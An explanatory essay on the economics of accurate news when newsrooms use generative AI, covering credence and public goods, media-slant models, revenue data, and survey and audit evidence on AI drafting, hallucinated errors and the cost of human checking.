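# Market incentives for accurate news when newsrooms use generative AI

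## What news outlets sell and how they are paid

A news outlet, such as a newspaper, broadcaster or news website, collects facts about current events and publishes reports of them. Most outlets sell their reports to readers and sell those readers' attention to advertisers. Economists have long studied how these two sources of income affect what outlets publish, and in particular whether an outlet earns more by being accurate. Generative AI, which is software that writes text on request, has reopened the question because it makes one part of the work, drafting, very cheap.

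Accuracy here means how closely a report matches the facts that the outlet could have established. An outlet that prints an official's wrong figure is inaccurate in this sense if it already had a document correcting the figure, but not if nobody could have known better that day. Accuracy costs money because reporters need time to establish facts and drafts need checking, the human or machine work of verifying them before publication. Outlets spend this money partly because of conscience and law. Beyond that, their spending depends on whether readers and advertisers reward them for it.

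### A product that buyers struggle to judge

Economists classify goods by when buyers learn their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality buyers learn only by drinking it. Buyers of a credence good may not know its quality even after using it. Medical treatment is a common example, since a patient who recovers cannot tell whether the treatment was necessary.

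Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, call information "the quintessential experience good", because people have to read a story to learn more than its headline reveals. Flew and Stepnik (2024), in *The Value of News*, add that news is a credence good, meaning that readers often can't judge its quality even after reading it. Readers can check a weather forecast the next day, but they usually never find out whether a report that a ministry overspent on a bridge was right, since that would mean obtaining the accounts. They therefore choose an outlet by its reputation, meaning how reliable they believe it is, and they may overestimate or underestimate its reliability.

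How well readers seem to judge news depends partly on how they are tested. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Angelucci and Prat ran eleven monthly surveys with 15,000 US participants and showed them a true and a fabricated version of major political stories. About 47% confidently picked the true version, 3% confidently picked the fabricated one, and the remaining half were unsure. This is less alarming than talk of "fake news" might suggest, but the test was arguably easy, because the stories were major ones and people don't ordinarily see the true and false versions side by side.

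### Benefits to people who do not pay

News is also, at least in part, a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot keep out people who don't pay. A speaker in Chicago Booth's *Why a Strong Economy Needs a Strong Press* compared news with national defence on both counts, but said that whether an outlet can exclude people is "very much a function of technology". A paywall (software that blocks articles for people without a subscription) keeps non-payers from reading the article but not from learning the facts, which no outlet can copyright. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that rivals repeat an important exclusive within hours, so the outlet that found it can charge only what readers will pay to know it today rather than tomorrow.

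Markets usually supply too little of a public good. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) argue in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* that this applies to news, because people who read an expensive investigation pass on what they learned in conversation, and neither they nor their listeners pay what the knowledge is worth. Political news has the further problem that each voter has reason to let other people do the reading, since a single vote rarely decides an election.

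James Hamilton put numbers on the gap in an article for Nieman Reports based on the book *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). In 1998 the Washington Post ran a series, "Deadly Force", on shootings by the city's police. At least nine people worked on it over about eight months, and Hamilton put the cost at $487,000. The police then tightened their rules on firing at people in cars and added training. Deaths from police shootings fell from 12 in 1998 to 4 in 1999. The calculation runs as follows:

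- Eight deaths averted, at the $9.2 million that US regulators assign to a "statistical life", come to $73.6 million.
- The extra training cost $4.195 million, which leaves about $69.4 million.
- Dividing by the $487,000 gives a little over $140 of benefit for each dollar of reporting, in the first year alone.

This estimate assumes that the series caused the whole fall, but a one-year drop in a small number could be partly due to chance. Even if the series caused only a tenth of the fall, the benefit would still be about fourteen times the cost, provided the training bill is scaled down in the same proportion. The Post received almost none of that benefit through subscriptions or advertising. The people whose lives the new rules saved were not paying for the series, and nobody knows who they were.

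### False statements, slant and missing stories

People who complain about bad news coverage tend to group together false statements, slant and stories that no outlet reports. Economic models treat these problems differently, and their remedies differ too.

Slant means selecting or framing facts so that a report leans toward one view, whether or not it contains a false statement. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) illustrates slant with coverage of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News opened by saying that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight while fending off ambushes. The New York Times wrote of "as many as 54 insurgents" killed and added that Iraqis disputed the toll. Al Jazeera's English site reported that the only corpses at the hospital were those of civilians, including a child. The three openings give different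 impressions of the battle, yet all of them could be free of false statements.

A false statement is the simpler case, because it leaves every reader worse informed or, at best, no better. Gentzkow and colleagues show this in a small model. For illustration, suppose a minister is equally likely to have taken a bribe or not, and an outlet's reporters reach the right answer 80% of the time. A reader without news can only guess and is right half the time, so a truthful outlet improves the reader's accuracy by 30 percentage points. Now suppose the outlet reports a bribe in a quarter of the cases where its reporters found none. If the minister is innocent, the report is right 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75). If the minister is guilty, it is right 85% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25). The average is 72.5%, which reduces the reader's gain to 22.5 points.

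In the model, distortion also costs the outlet money. Reading takes time, and people read only if the gain exceeds the value of that time. If that value varies evenly across the public from 0 to 50 points, 60% of people read the truthful outlet and 45% the distorting one. If advertising income per reader is fixed, distortion cuts the outlet's revenue by a quarter, so profit alone gives the outlet a reason to report accurately. This result depends on strong assumptions: all readers want the same thing, the outlet cares only about profit, the facts reach it at no cost, and readers know how it reports before they choose it. The last is plainly doubtful for a credence good.

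Slant by selection has no such clear ranking. An outlet that always picks the facts most favourable to one party best helps some readers make decisions, and an outlet that picks those most favourable to the other party best helps others. Gentzkow and colleagues conclude that a "centrist" selection has no special standing. This makes slant much harder to regulate than falsehood, because a regulator would first have to decide where the centre lies.

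A story may be missing because the outlet held it back or because it never paid to find it. Gentzkow and colleagues group held-back stories with false reports, since hiding a known scandal also takes information from the reader. Their model does not cover stories nobody looked for, because it assumes that outlets receive facts for free. Failing to look may well be the most common failure, and readers are the least likely to notice it because there is nothing on the page to doubt. They learn of the gap only if another outlet publishes the story.

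### Bias that readers want and bias that others impose

Demand-driven bias is slant that outlets give readers because it is profitable. One source is belief confirmation, the satisfaction readers get from news that agrees with what they already think. An owner with no political views who cared only about income would still choose this slant.

Bias can also come from the supply side, from people who want the public to believe something. An owner may accept lower profits to sway voters, but an outlet that slants everything loses the audience it hoped to sway. Reporters and editors may also have causes they want to promote. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a model by Baron in which journalists accept lower pay in return for freedom to slant their reports, so even a profit-seeking owner may tolerate the slant. Advertisers may dislike close reporting on their products. Governments also have many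 ways to influence coverage. In April 2004, CBS News had photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. It postponed the broadcast after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, telephoned its anchor, Dan Rather.

Competition makes it harder for a government to suppress a story. CBS held the Abu Ghraib photographs for about two weeks at the Pentagon's request, then broadcast them after learning that the reporter Seymour Hersh was about to publish some of them in the New Yorker. Gentzkow and Shapiro illustrate this with a simplified version of a model by Besley and Prat. Suppose a damaging story would earn $1 million for an outlet that printed it alone, and the government would pay up to $5 million in total to bury it. Each outlet that has the story must receive at least $1 million to stay silent, so the government can afford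 to silence three outlets but not six. Competition gives no such protection against demand-driven bias, since rivals also profit from telling their readers what they like to hear.

Capozza and colleagues consider it an open question whether bias comes mainly from supply or demand. Cheap drafting affects demand-driven bias more directly, because an outlet that can rewrite a story at almost no cost can tailor it to many more kinds of reader.

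### Income from advertisers and from readers

For most of the twentieth century, news outlets got most of their revenue from advertisers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this a "peculiar, but workable" answer to the public-good problem, in which reporting attracted readers, readers attracted advertisers, and advertising funded a good that nobody could sell at its full value. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023) gives the US figures from 1956 to 2022, not adjusted for inflation.

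| Year | Advertising ($ billion) | Circulation, i.e. payments by readers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 1980 | 14.8 | 5.5 |
| 2005 | 49.4 | 10.7 |
| 2012 | 25.3 | 10.4 |
| 2020 | 9.6 | 11.1 |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 11.6 |

Advertising income fell by 80% between 2005 and 2022, while circulation income stayed near $11 billion, a decline after inflation. The industry's combined income from the two sources shrank by almost two thirds. In 2020 readers paid more than advertisers for the first time in the series, because advertising income had fallen while readers paid about what they always had. The figures after 2012 are Pew Research Center estimates based on the accounts of publicly traded companies, of which only four remained in 2022. The series ends before generative AI could have had much effect.

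Some newspapers cut coverage when they lost advertising. Capozza and colleagues cite work by Djourelova, Durante and Martin on Craigslist, a classified advertising website that spread across US cities in stages. The local newspapers that had depended most on classified ads cut newsroom staff and covered less local politics. In Norway, however, Bhuller and co-authors found that when broadband reached towns and newspaper revenues fell, local outlets cut costs but published less tabloid material and more serious news that readers could not easily find elsewhere.

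Subscriptions reward an outlet for remaining worth having over months, because readers decide whether to pay when they sign up and again at each renewal. Online advertisers pay article by article for engagement, meaning measured reader attention such as clicks, shares and reading time, which pulls content toward whatever people click on. A printed paper sold its sections together, so the sports pages could help fund court reporting, but this cross-subsidy is weaker online. The mix of income varies widely between outlets. The New York Times gets about 69% of its revenue from subscriptions and 20% from advertising, while many digital outlets rely mainly on advertising, and only one in five Americans pays for online news. Subscription outlets also have reason to seek engagement, because they find many of their new subscribers through social media and news aggregators that rank articles by it.

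### What changes when a draft costs almost nothing

A generative language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, which words tend to follow which. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. Further training makes its answers more useful, but a likely sentence can still be false. For example, an invented quotation from a mayor has the same form as a real one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such errors arise in training wherever the model cannot distinguish false statements from facts, and persist because most tests of models reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026)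 also covers a proof by Xu and co-authors that no such model can be free of falsehoods on every possible input, and evidence that larger models have fairly good internal signals of their own uncertainty. Better models and better scoring can therefore make errors rarer, but an editor cannot assume that a well-written draft is correct.

Newsrooms already use generative AI, and an invented example shows how it can affect their costs. Suppose a routine article costs $200 to draft and $60 to check. With $5,200 a day, an outlet that checks everything publishes 20 articles, and one that checks nothing publishes 26. If drafting falls to $2 per article, the first outlet can publish about 84 articles and the second 2,600. Skipping the check still saves $60 per article, but it now lets an outlet publish about 31 times as many articles, up from 1.3 times. Checking would be hard to afford if income depended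 only on volume, but the 2,600 unchecked articles might earn very little if readers could tell the difference and paid for accuracy.

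## How newsrooms use generative AI and what checking costs

Drafting is one of many steps between an event and a published article, and AI cuts the cost of some steps much more than others. To cover a town council meeting, a reporter gets a record of what people said, spots the agenda item that matters, telephones the residents it affects and writes the article. An editor then reads it and publishes it with a headline and a short summary.

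Software can transcribe a recorded meeting in minutes. *Future Newsrooms Study 2026*, by FT Strategies (the Financial Times's consultancy) and WAN-IFRA (the world association of news publishers), describes Scribe, a tool at the Philadelphia Inquirer that transcribes videos of public meetings so that reporters can follow many towns and school districts. A language model can then suggest which passages contain a story, write a draft and propose headlines. An editor can quickly compare the draft with the transcript, but the telephone calls to check the facts take as long as before. Finding out whether a treasurer gave the council the right figure may take days, because the answer is not in the transcript.

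Newsrooms automated some writing long before language models. *Without journalists, there is no journalism* (Peña-Fernández et al., 2023) describes how the Associated Press, Reuters and others connected fixed templates to databases, mostly to report weather, company results and sport. If the template and the data are right, the article is too, so an editor can check the template once and then rely on it. A language model writes each draft afresh, so one accurate draft is little evidence that the next will be accurate.

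### How much published news AI writes

The largest measurement comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, scored each article segment by segment and then labelled the whole article human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and about 4% mixed, or 9.1% altogether.

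The figure depends on the detector, Pangram, and some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes it. False alarms seem rare. When Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, it flagged five of them, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms. The boundaries between the labels are less certain. In a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with about 98% of Pangram's human labels but only 78% of its AI labels, partly because the two programs treat mixed texts differently. A mixed label also doesn't show whether a reporter used AI to tidy a few sentences or to write most of the piece.

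AI use varied a great deal between newspapers. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. A minority of heavy users raised the average for the smaller papers, whose median share was only about 3%. Ownership also seems to matter. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%. Pangram flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish.

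Weather ranked highest, at 27.7%, followed by science and technology at 16.1% and health at 11.7%. Crime and war were each at about 5% or less. Weather reports suit automation because their facts come from a database, which isn't true of health reports. At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged about 4.6% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives, who work outside the newsroom's routines.

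Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, since newspapers that print machine-written articles may also employ fewer editors, and the mix of topics may differ. Still, these articles were published, so the errors remained after whatever checking the newspapers had done. Only 7 of 200 flagged articles disclosed the use of AI, so few readers could have known to be careful.

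### What journalists and editors report

Surveys suggest that journalists mostly use AI for tasks other than writing articles. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a representative survey of 1,004 UK journalists in late 2024, found that 56% used AI at work at least weekly. At least once a month, 49% used it for transcription or captions, 12% for checking facts or sources and 10% for first drafts.

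More recent surveys use less careful samples but have similar results. Abramo (2026) reports in *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* on a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by Cision, a public relations company. The share who did not use AI fell from 33% to 21% in a year, and 43% used it for research and fact-checking. FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA received 448 responses from newsrooms in 86 countries. Mayhew (2026) notes in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* that most respondents were editors or executives, who may not know everything their staff do. Of these newsrooms, 78% used AI for transcription and translation, but only 10% let it do that work autonomously, and no more than 4% did so for any other task. Newsrooms were slowest to use it for drafting, story ideas and images, where the public would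 see a mistake and blame the outlet.

This is compatible with 9% of articles carrying signs of AI partly because few writers account for those articles. Russell and colleagues found AI text under the names of 1,453 of 34,608 authors, about 4%. They also followed ten experienced reporters, chosen because they already had several flagged articles. The share of these reporters' work that Pangram flagged rose from nearly nothing before ChatGPT's release to 40% in 2025, and none of the ten disclosed any AI use to readers. Reporters who don't tell readers may also not tell their editors or report AI use in surveys.

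Newsrooms have so far gained from AI mainly through lower costs. Of more than 100 media leaders in 2025, 75% reported greater efficiency and 9% could point to direct revenue gains, according to All About Newspapers' *WAN-IFRA's 6th AI report reveals publishers' perspective on value equation*. In the 2026 study by FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, 42% of newsrooms judged AI mainly by time saved. In the same study, 43% expected it to reduce their staff over the next three years, and 39% expected to publish more within a year. A newsroom that does both will have fewer people to check more articles.

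### Internal rules

Most newsrooms with AI policies forbid staff to write articles or make images with AI, according to *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews in the Columbia Journalism Review. Bloomberg News tells its journalists not to use AI to write or edit a story from scratch, publishes nothing without human oversight, and holds each journalist responsible for every word under their name. At Reuters, a committee under the editor-in-chief meets monthly to test AI tools against the agency's standards and can shut a tool down.

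Russell and colleagues looked for public AI policies at 200 newspapers that had published flagged articles and found them at only 14. Two of these policies prohibited AI and twelve allowed it under conditions. Some newspapers may have internal rules that they don't publish.

A rule that "a human checks everything" also doesn't specify what checking involves. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, found that newsroom policies agree on human supervision and verification but that few make these priorities concrete. An editor might read the draft for sense, compare each quotation with a recording, or telephone the people in the story again. All three count as human oversight, but they have very different costs. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish outlet Zetland, told CJR that probably nobody ever looks at its AI policy and that the journalists' shared habits matter more.

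### When checking pays

A simple rule shows how an outlet that cared only about income would decide. The rule is an illustration, not an established model. Let p be the chance that a draft contains an error, and let q be feedback, the probability that readers later learn whether the report was true. L is the income that the outlet loses if the error comes to light, and c is the cost of checking. If checking catches every error, it pays when

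p × q × L > c.

Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error, readers find out about one error in five, an exposed error costs the outlet $2,000 and a check costs $30. The expected loss from skipping the check is 0.05 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $20, so the outlet saves $10 by not checking. If readers found out about two errors in five, the expected loss would be $40 and the outlet would check. The outlet breaks even when readers find out about 30% of errors. Harm to readers affects this decision only through what an exposed error costs the outlet, so an outlet that follows the rule can publish an error that does far more than $30 of harm to the public.

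The cost of drafting doesn't appear in the formula either, so checking an article is worth the same whether it cost $200 or $2 to write. But cheap drafting can increase the number of articles. An outlet that checks every article spends $600 a day on checking if it publishes 20 and $6,000 if it publishes 200. An outlet that checks nothing would publish about one article with an error a day at the lower volume and ten at the higher, though the error rate per article is the same.

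In practice the larger number probably also raises c. If $30 buys half an hour of an editor's time, 200 checks take 100 hours a day, or more than twelve editors working eight-hour shifts. A newsroom with three editors must hire, pay overtime or hurry. Hurried editors miss errors, which weakens the case for paying them to check. If readers learn of two errors in five but the editor catches only 60% of errors, the check saves $24 rather than $40, so it no longer covers its $30 cost.

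AI drafts may also have a higher p, which should make outlets check more. Putting the 41% that Russell and colleagues found into the formula, with q back at 0.2, gives an expected loss of $164 per article, which easily justifies a $30 check. Some newspapers printed these articles anyway. Perhaps their editors checked and missed the errors, or perhaps the papers expected to lose very little. Skipping a $30 check at this error rate makes financial sense if q × L is below about $73. That could be true of a small paper without local rivals, and some of the errors were minor. For example, one article about a newspaper's own history misstated how many days a week the paper is printed.

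### A human check on every story in Norway

For *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (2026), Christoph Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations what their human checks cost. None had measured the cost, so the figures are estimates. Trattner directs a research centre that two of the organisations help to fund, and is preparing a grant application with the third.

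VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day. For each one, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details, but it doesn't write the article. A second model checks the suggestions. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist checks what is left, and in some newsrooms so does an editor.

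At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily with 15 to 20 stories of its own a day, AI writes a short version of each finished article. The paper's development editor estimated that the reporter needs a few seconds to two minutes to check it, and that an editor then spends another one or two minutes on it. Without AI, the reporter would need three to five minutes to write it. About one in ten of the short versions needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point, and as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

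The cost of checking, c in the rule, is very low here. At an assumed $60 an hour, a three-minute check costs $3, so the outlet in the example would gain from it even if readers found out about only one error in five. The check costs so little because the reporter has just done the work and knows what the short version should say. Trattner contrasts this with office workers, who often have to check material on a subject that someone else researched. In a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, rework used up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved.

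This limits how far the Norwegian figures apply to whole articles. If AI drafts the council story from a transcript and no reporter was at the meeting, nobody in the newsroom already knows whether the draft is right. The editor has to do part of the reporting to check it, so a higher c offsets some of the saving on drafting. Even within one media group, views on the error rate differ by task. The Bergens Tidende editor wrote that hallucinations, statements the language model invents, "almost never" appear in the short versions, while a member of the AI unit at Schibsted, the paper's owner, called them "surprisingly common" in AI content generally.

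Fjell-Ljom, a small local newspaper in Røros, tried AI on hundreds of stories. Its editors concluded that a good model is not enough and that the newsroom has to control the whole workflow (Vold, 2026, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*).

### Editors under strain

In 2026 Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*. Almost all the newsrooms treated human oversight as their main safeguard, and several said it was under strain. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI work at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said oversight falls on middle managers whose days are already full. Sannuta Raghu of Scroll, an Indian news site, said that staff now go over AI-assisted text with a "fine-tooth comb" where they would once have been comfortable publishing it, and that this tires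 them. Scroll has therefore limited how much AI-assisted output each person reviews.

Scroll's cap gives up some of the extra volume that AI drafting makes possible so that the checks stay worth doing. Such a cap would be expensive for an outlet that earns its money from volume. Other newsrooms may also struggle to tell when they need one, because the record of an approved draft doesn't show whether the editor was tired or alert.

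Reviewers miss errors because of automation bias as well as tiredness. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in aviation and medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. The Reuters Institute article also cites experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave with 1,372 participants, who adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and grew more confident as they did so. Editors may be more careful than the participants because their own reputations are at stake.

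The little direct evidence on journalists suggests that they can miss errors in AI drafts. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a study in which two professional journalists turned articles into short videos using scripts drafted by AI. An editor found six major and eight minor errors in the results. The AI had introduced four of the major and five of the minor ones, and the journalists had not caught them before filming. One script included the term "training railings". Asked whether this was a real term, the journalist answered, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The study is very small, and most of the errors were matters of style and content rather than false claims, but it shows that experience alone doesn't guarantee a sceptical reading.

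Checking may also be unpleasant work, which affects how well people do it. In the Reuters Institute's UK survey, frequent AI users were more likely than others to say they spent too much time on low-level tasks. Checking AI output could be one of those tasks, but journalists with a lot of dull work may also turn to AI for relief. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot separate these two explanations.

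### Whether AI makes checking cheaper

Software can already take over parts of a check, such as searching a transcript for a quotation, but judging whether a claim is true is harder. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of language models on newsroom-style work with documents, notes that having a model review its own answers, or comparing several answers, catches some mistakes but adds cost and can miss subtle ones. One professional fact-checker interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) said that AI may miss the difference between what a speaker said and what the speaker meant. The same person had seen AI systems summarise the evidence when they should have argued whether it supported the claim.

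These judgements are about models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved quickly since. Axios, an American news company, has an editing tool that suggests clearer sentences and better grammar. In July 2026 Axios's head of standards, Eileen O'Reilly, told CJR that the tool still could not be trusted to check facts, since it missed some errors and flagged some correct statements as wrong, but that the company was getting much closer. False alarms matter for c because a person has to look into each one.

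Human drafts contain errors too, and a model might help find them. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) notes that recent research has concentrated on language models' errors. It uses published corrections to classify mistakes in human writing and tests how well models detect them. If a cheap tool caught even some of these mistakes, outlets that never paid for a full check could become more accurate.

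An imperfect tool can also make an outlet less accurate. Suppose an AI check costs $1 and catches half of all errors, while a human check still costs $30 and catches all of them. The other figures stay the same.

| | Readers learn of 1 error in 5 (q = 0.2) | Readers learn of 2 errors in 5 (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no check | $20 | $40 |
| Most profitable choice without the AI tool | No check | Human check |
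| Share of articles published with an error | 5% | 0% |
| Expected loss after the AI check | $10 | $20 |
| Most profitable choice with the AI tool | AI check only | AI check only |
| Share of articles published with an error | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The tool halves the errors at the outlet that previously checked nothing. At the outlet that previously paid an editor, the tool reduces the risk enough that paying the editor $30 is no longer profitable, and the error rate rises from zero to 2.5%. Both outlets make more money than before. Real editors miss some errors, so the second outlet would lose less accuracy than the table shows, but it would still lose some as long as the editor catches more errors than the tool does.

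VG has kept both checks. Its second model removes poor suggestions before any journalist sees them, and people still review every one that passes. The human check is affordable for a headline or a list of search terms, which a journalist can judge in moments. It would cost far more for a 700-word article about a meeting that no reporter attended, and a newsroom short of money would have a much stronger reason to drop it.

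## Readers who prefer news that confirms their beliefs

An outlet that skips a check saves money on one article. It can also earn more by slanting its articles toward what readers already believe, which is called demand-driven bias.

Economists often analyse such slant with a model of newspapers from *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005). In its example, US unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper reports this under the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and leaves out the old rate. Another uses the headline "Turnaround in Sight" and gives the rise but not the level.

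In the model, an outlet learns some facts, which a single number d sums up. Suppose d measures how the economy is doing, with 0 for an ordinary month, positive numbers for bad news and negative numbers for good news. The outlet adds slant s, so its report is d + s. A reader who expected b gets this much value from reading:

U = ū − χs² − φ(d + s − b)² − P

Here ū is the value of news that is free of slant and agrees with the reader, and P is the price. The term χs² (χ is the Greek letter chi) is the loss from slant, which makes the reader work harder to find out what really happened. The term φ(d + s − b)² (φ is phi) is the loss from disagreement, the displeasure of reading news that contradicts one's beliefs. Because both terms are squared, a little slant causes the reader almost no loss and a lot of slant causes a large one.

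The outlet that pleases this reader most chooses s to make the two losses together as small as possible. A small increase in s changes the loss from slant at the rate 2χs and the loss from disagreement at the rate 2φ(d + s − b). At the best point these two rates add up to zero, which gives

s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ).

The report is then (χd + φb)/(χ + φ), a weighted average of the facts and the reader's belief. Suppose the facts are fairly bad (d = 4), the reader expected an ordinary month (b = 0), χ is 3 and φ is 1. The outlet therefore reports 3, a slant of −1.

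| Report | Slant | Loss from slant | Loss from disagreement | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the facts) | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | −2 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 0 (the reader's belief) | −4 | 48 | 0 | 48 |

This reader prefers mildly softened news to the plain facts, but would hate an outlet that pretended nothing had happened. A reader who wants only information (φ = 0) would get the plain 4.

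The reader in this example has no political leaning, since 0 is the true long-run average. The slant arises because the reader doesn't like having to change their mind. The reader also knows the outlet's habits, because outlets in the model announce how they slant before anyone buys. Mullainathan and Shleifer offer this as a rough picture of readers getting to know a newspaper over years. That is a generous assumption for a credence good like news, since readers often can't judge its accuracy even after reading it.

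### One outlet or two

If all readers share the belief b, a single outlet slants by the amount the formula gives and charges them everything the news is worth to them. Adding a competitor does not reduce the slant, because a rival that printed the plain facts would offer each reader in the example 4 units less value and would lose them all. Both outlets therefore slant identically and compete only on price, which falls to the cost of production. The same happens with ten outlets. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that coverage of disliked foreign countries and of crime may fit this case, because most readers in one country see them the same way.

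The result changes when readers' beliefs differ. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from −4 (optimists) to 4 (pessimists), with χ and φ as before. A single outlet that wants to keep every reader slants its reports toward the middle belief, 0, so it still reports 3 when the facts are 4. If beliefs were much further apart, it would give up some readers.

In the model, two competing outlets position themselves at −6 and 6, one and a half times as extreme as their most extreme readers, rather than at −2 and 2, the middle of each half of the public. The distance weakens price competition, because the reader in the middle finds the two papers less alike and a small price cut wins fewer customers. Each outlet can charge 24 in the model's units, compared with 8 at −2 and 2, and still keep half the readers. If one outlet alone moved even further out, it would lose more from having fewer readers than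 it gained from a higher price.

When the facts are 4, the optimists' outlet now reports 1.5 and the pessimists' outlet 4.5. Even the most pessimistic reader would have preferred a report of 4. An observer therefore can't judge how extreme readers are by how extreme their outlets are. In the model, a new left-wing outlet may also push a town's existing moderate paper to the right.

Yet someone who reads both papers may be better informed than before. In the model, outlets slant by leaving facts out. Suppose there are ten facts about the economy, seven bad and three good. The optimists' paper drops three of the bad ones, the pessimists' paper drops one of the good ones, and a reader of both sees all ten. Mullainathan and Shleifer's example is the Monica Lewinsky affair, in which left-wing outlets published whatever excused President Clinton and right-wing outlets published whatever incriminated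 him.

Reading both papers helps only if they slant the same story in opposite directions. If the facts were as bad as 10, beyond both outlets' positions, the papers would report 6 and 9, and someone who read both would learn no more than a reader of the gloomier one. Where everyone shares a belief, all the papers leave out the same facts, so reading more of them doesn't help. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does, but their conclusion is about a hypothetical person who reads everything. The typical reader, who sees one paper, gets a less accurate account when there are two outlets than when there is only one.

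### A separate version for each reader

With generative AI, an outlet is no longer limited to one version of each story, though outlets could already personalise news in other ways. Capozza and colleagues distinguish choosing which articles a reader sees, changing the headline or picture, and rewriting the text. Choosing articles lets an outlet vary slant considerably from reader to reader, since about two thirds of the variation in slant among articles from the 100 most-visited US news sites is within outlets. Rewriting lets an outlet slant any story, including one it has covered only once.

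An outlet that knows a reader's belief b can use Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula to write a version for that reader alone, a case they did not consider. When the facts are 4, these versions run from 2 for the most optimistic reader to 4 for the most pessimistic. On average over many stories, a reader with belief b values a personal version by φ²b²/(χ + φ) more than the version aimed at the middle. The gain is 4 units for a reader at either extreme and zero for a reader at 0. Few readers gain enough to justify another version that costs $200 of a reporter's time, but nearly everyone except readers very close to 0 gains enough to justify one that costs a few cents.

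To compare the three arrangements, Mullainathan and Shleifer's measure of bias is useful: square the slant that each reader gets, then average over readers.

| Arrangement | Reports when the facts are 4 | Average squared slant |
|---|---|---|
| One outlet, one version | 3 | 1.00 |
| A version for each reader | 2 to 4 | 1.33 |
| Two outlets, one version each | 1.5 and 4.5 | 3.25 |

News tailored to each reader leaves the average reader worse informed than a single outlet aimed at the middle, but better informed than two rival outlets at the extremes. The rival outlets exaggerate their slant to differ from each other, whereas tailored news contains only as much slant as its reader likes. The fear that AI will make news more partisan may therefore be mistaken, at least in countries whose media are already polarised.

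A more worrying prediction is that if every outlet knows what a reader believes, they will all give that reader the same slant, just as competing papers do when the whole public agrees. The reader can then no longer find the facts that slant leaves out by reading several sources. They would have to see versions written for other people, which they aren't normally shown.

The model supports these predictions if outlets know each reader's beliefs and can charge each reader a separate price. If everyone pays the same price, an outlet might still earn more by specialising in one side. Outlets must usually guess beliefs from behaviour, but a reader may click only because a headline was hard to resist. This problem matters more for content tuned to attract clicks.

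Other predictions depend on assumptions about how AI changes the model's parameters. The cost of slant could fall because a language model can leave out a fact and still produce a smooth article. If χ dropped from 3 to 1, the outlet in the first example would report 2 instead of 3. The cost could also rise, because readers who compare versions may notice that an outlet tells different people different things. If χ rose to 7, the outlet would report 3.5. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that their results hold even if the outlet bears this cost, for instance through its reputation.

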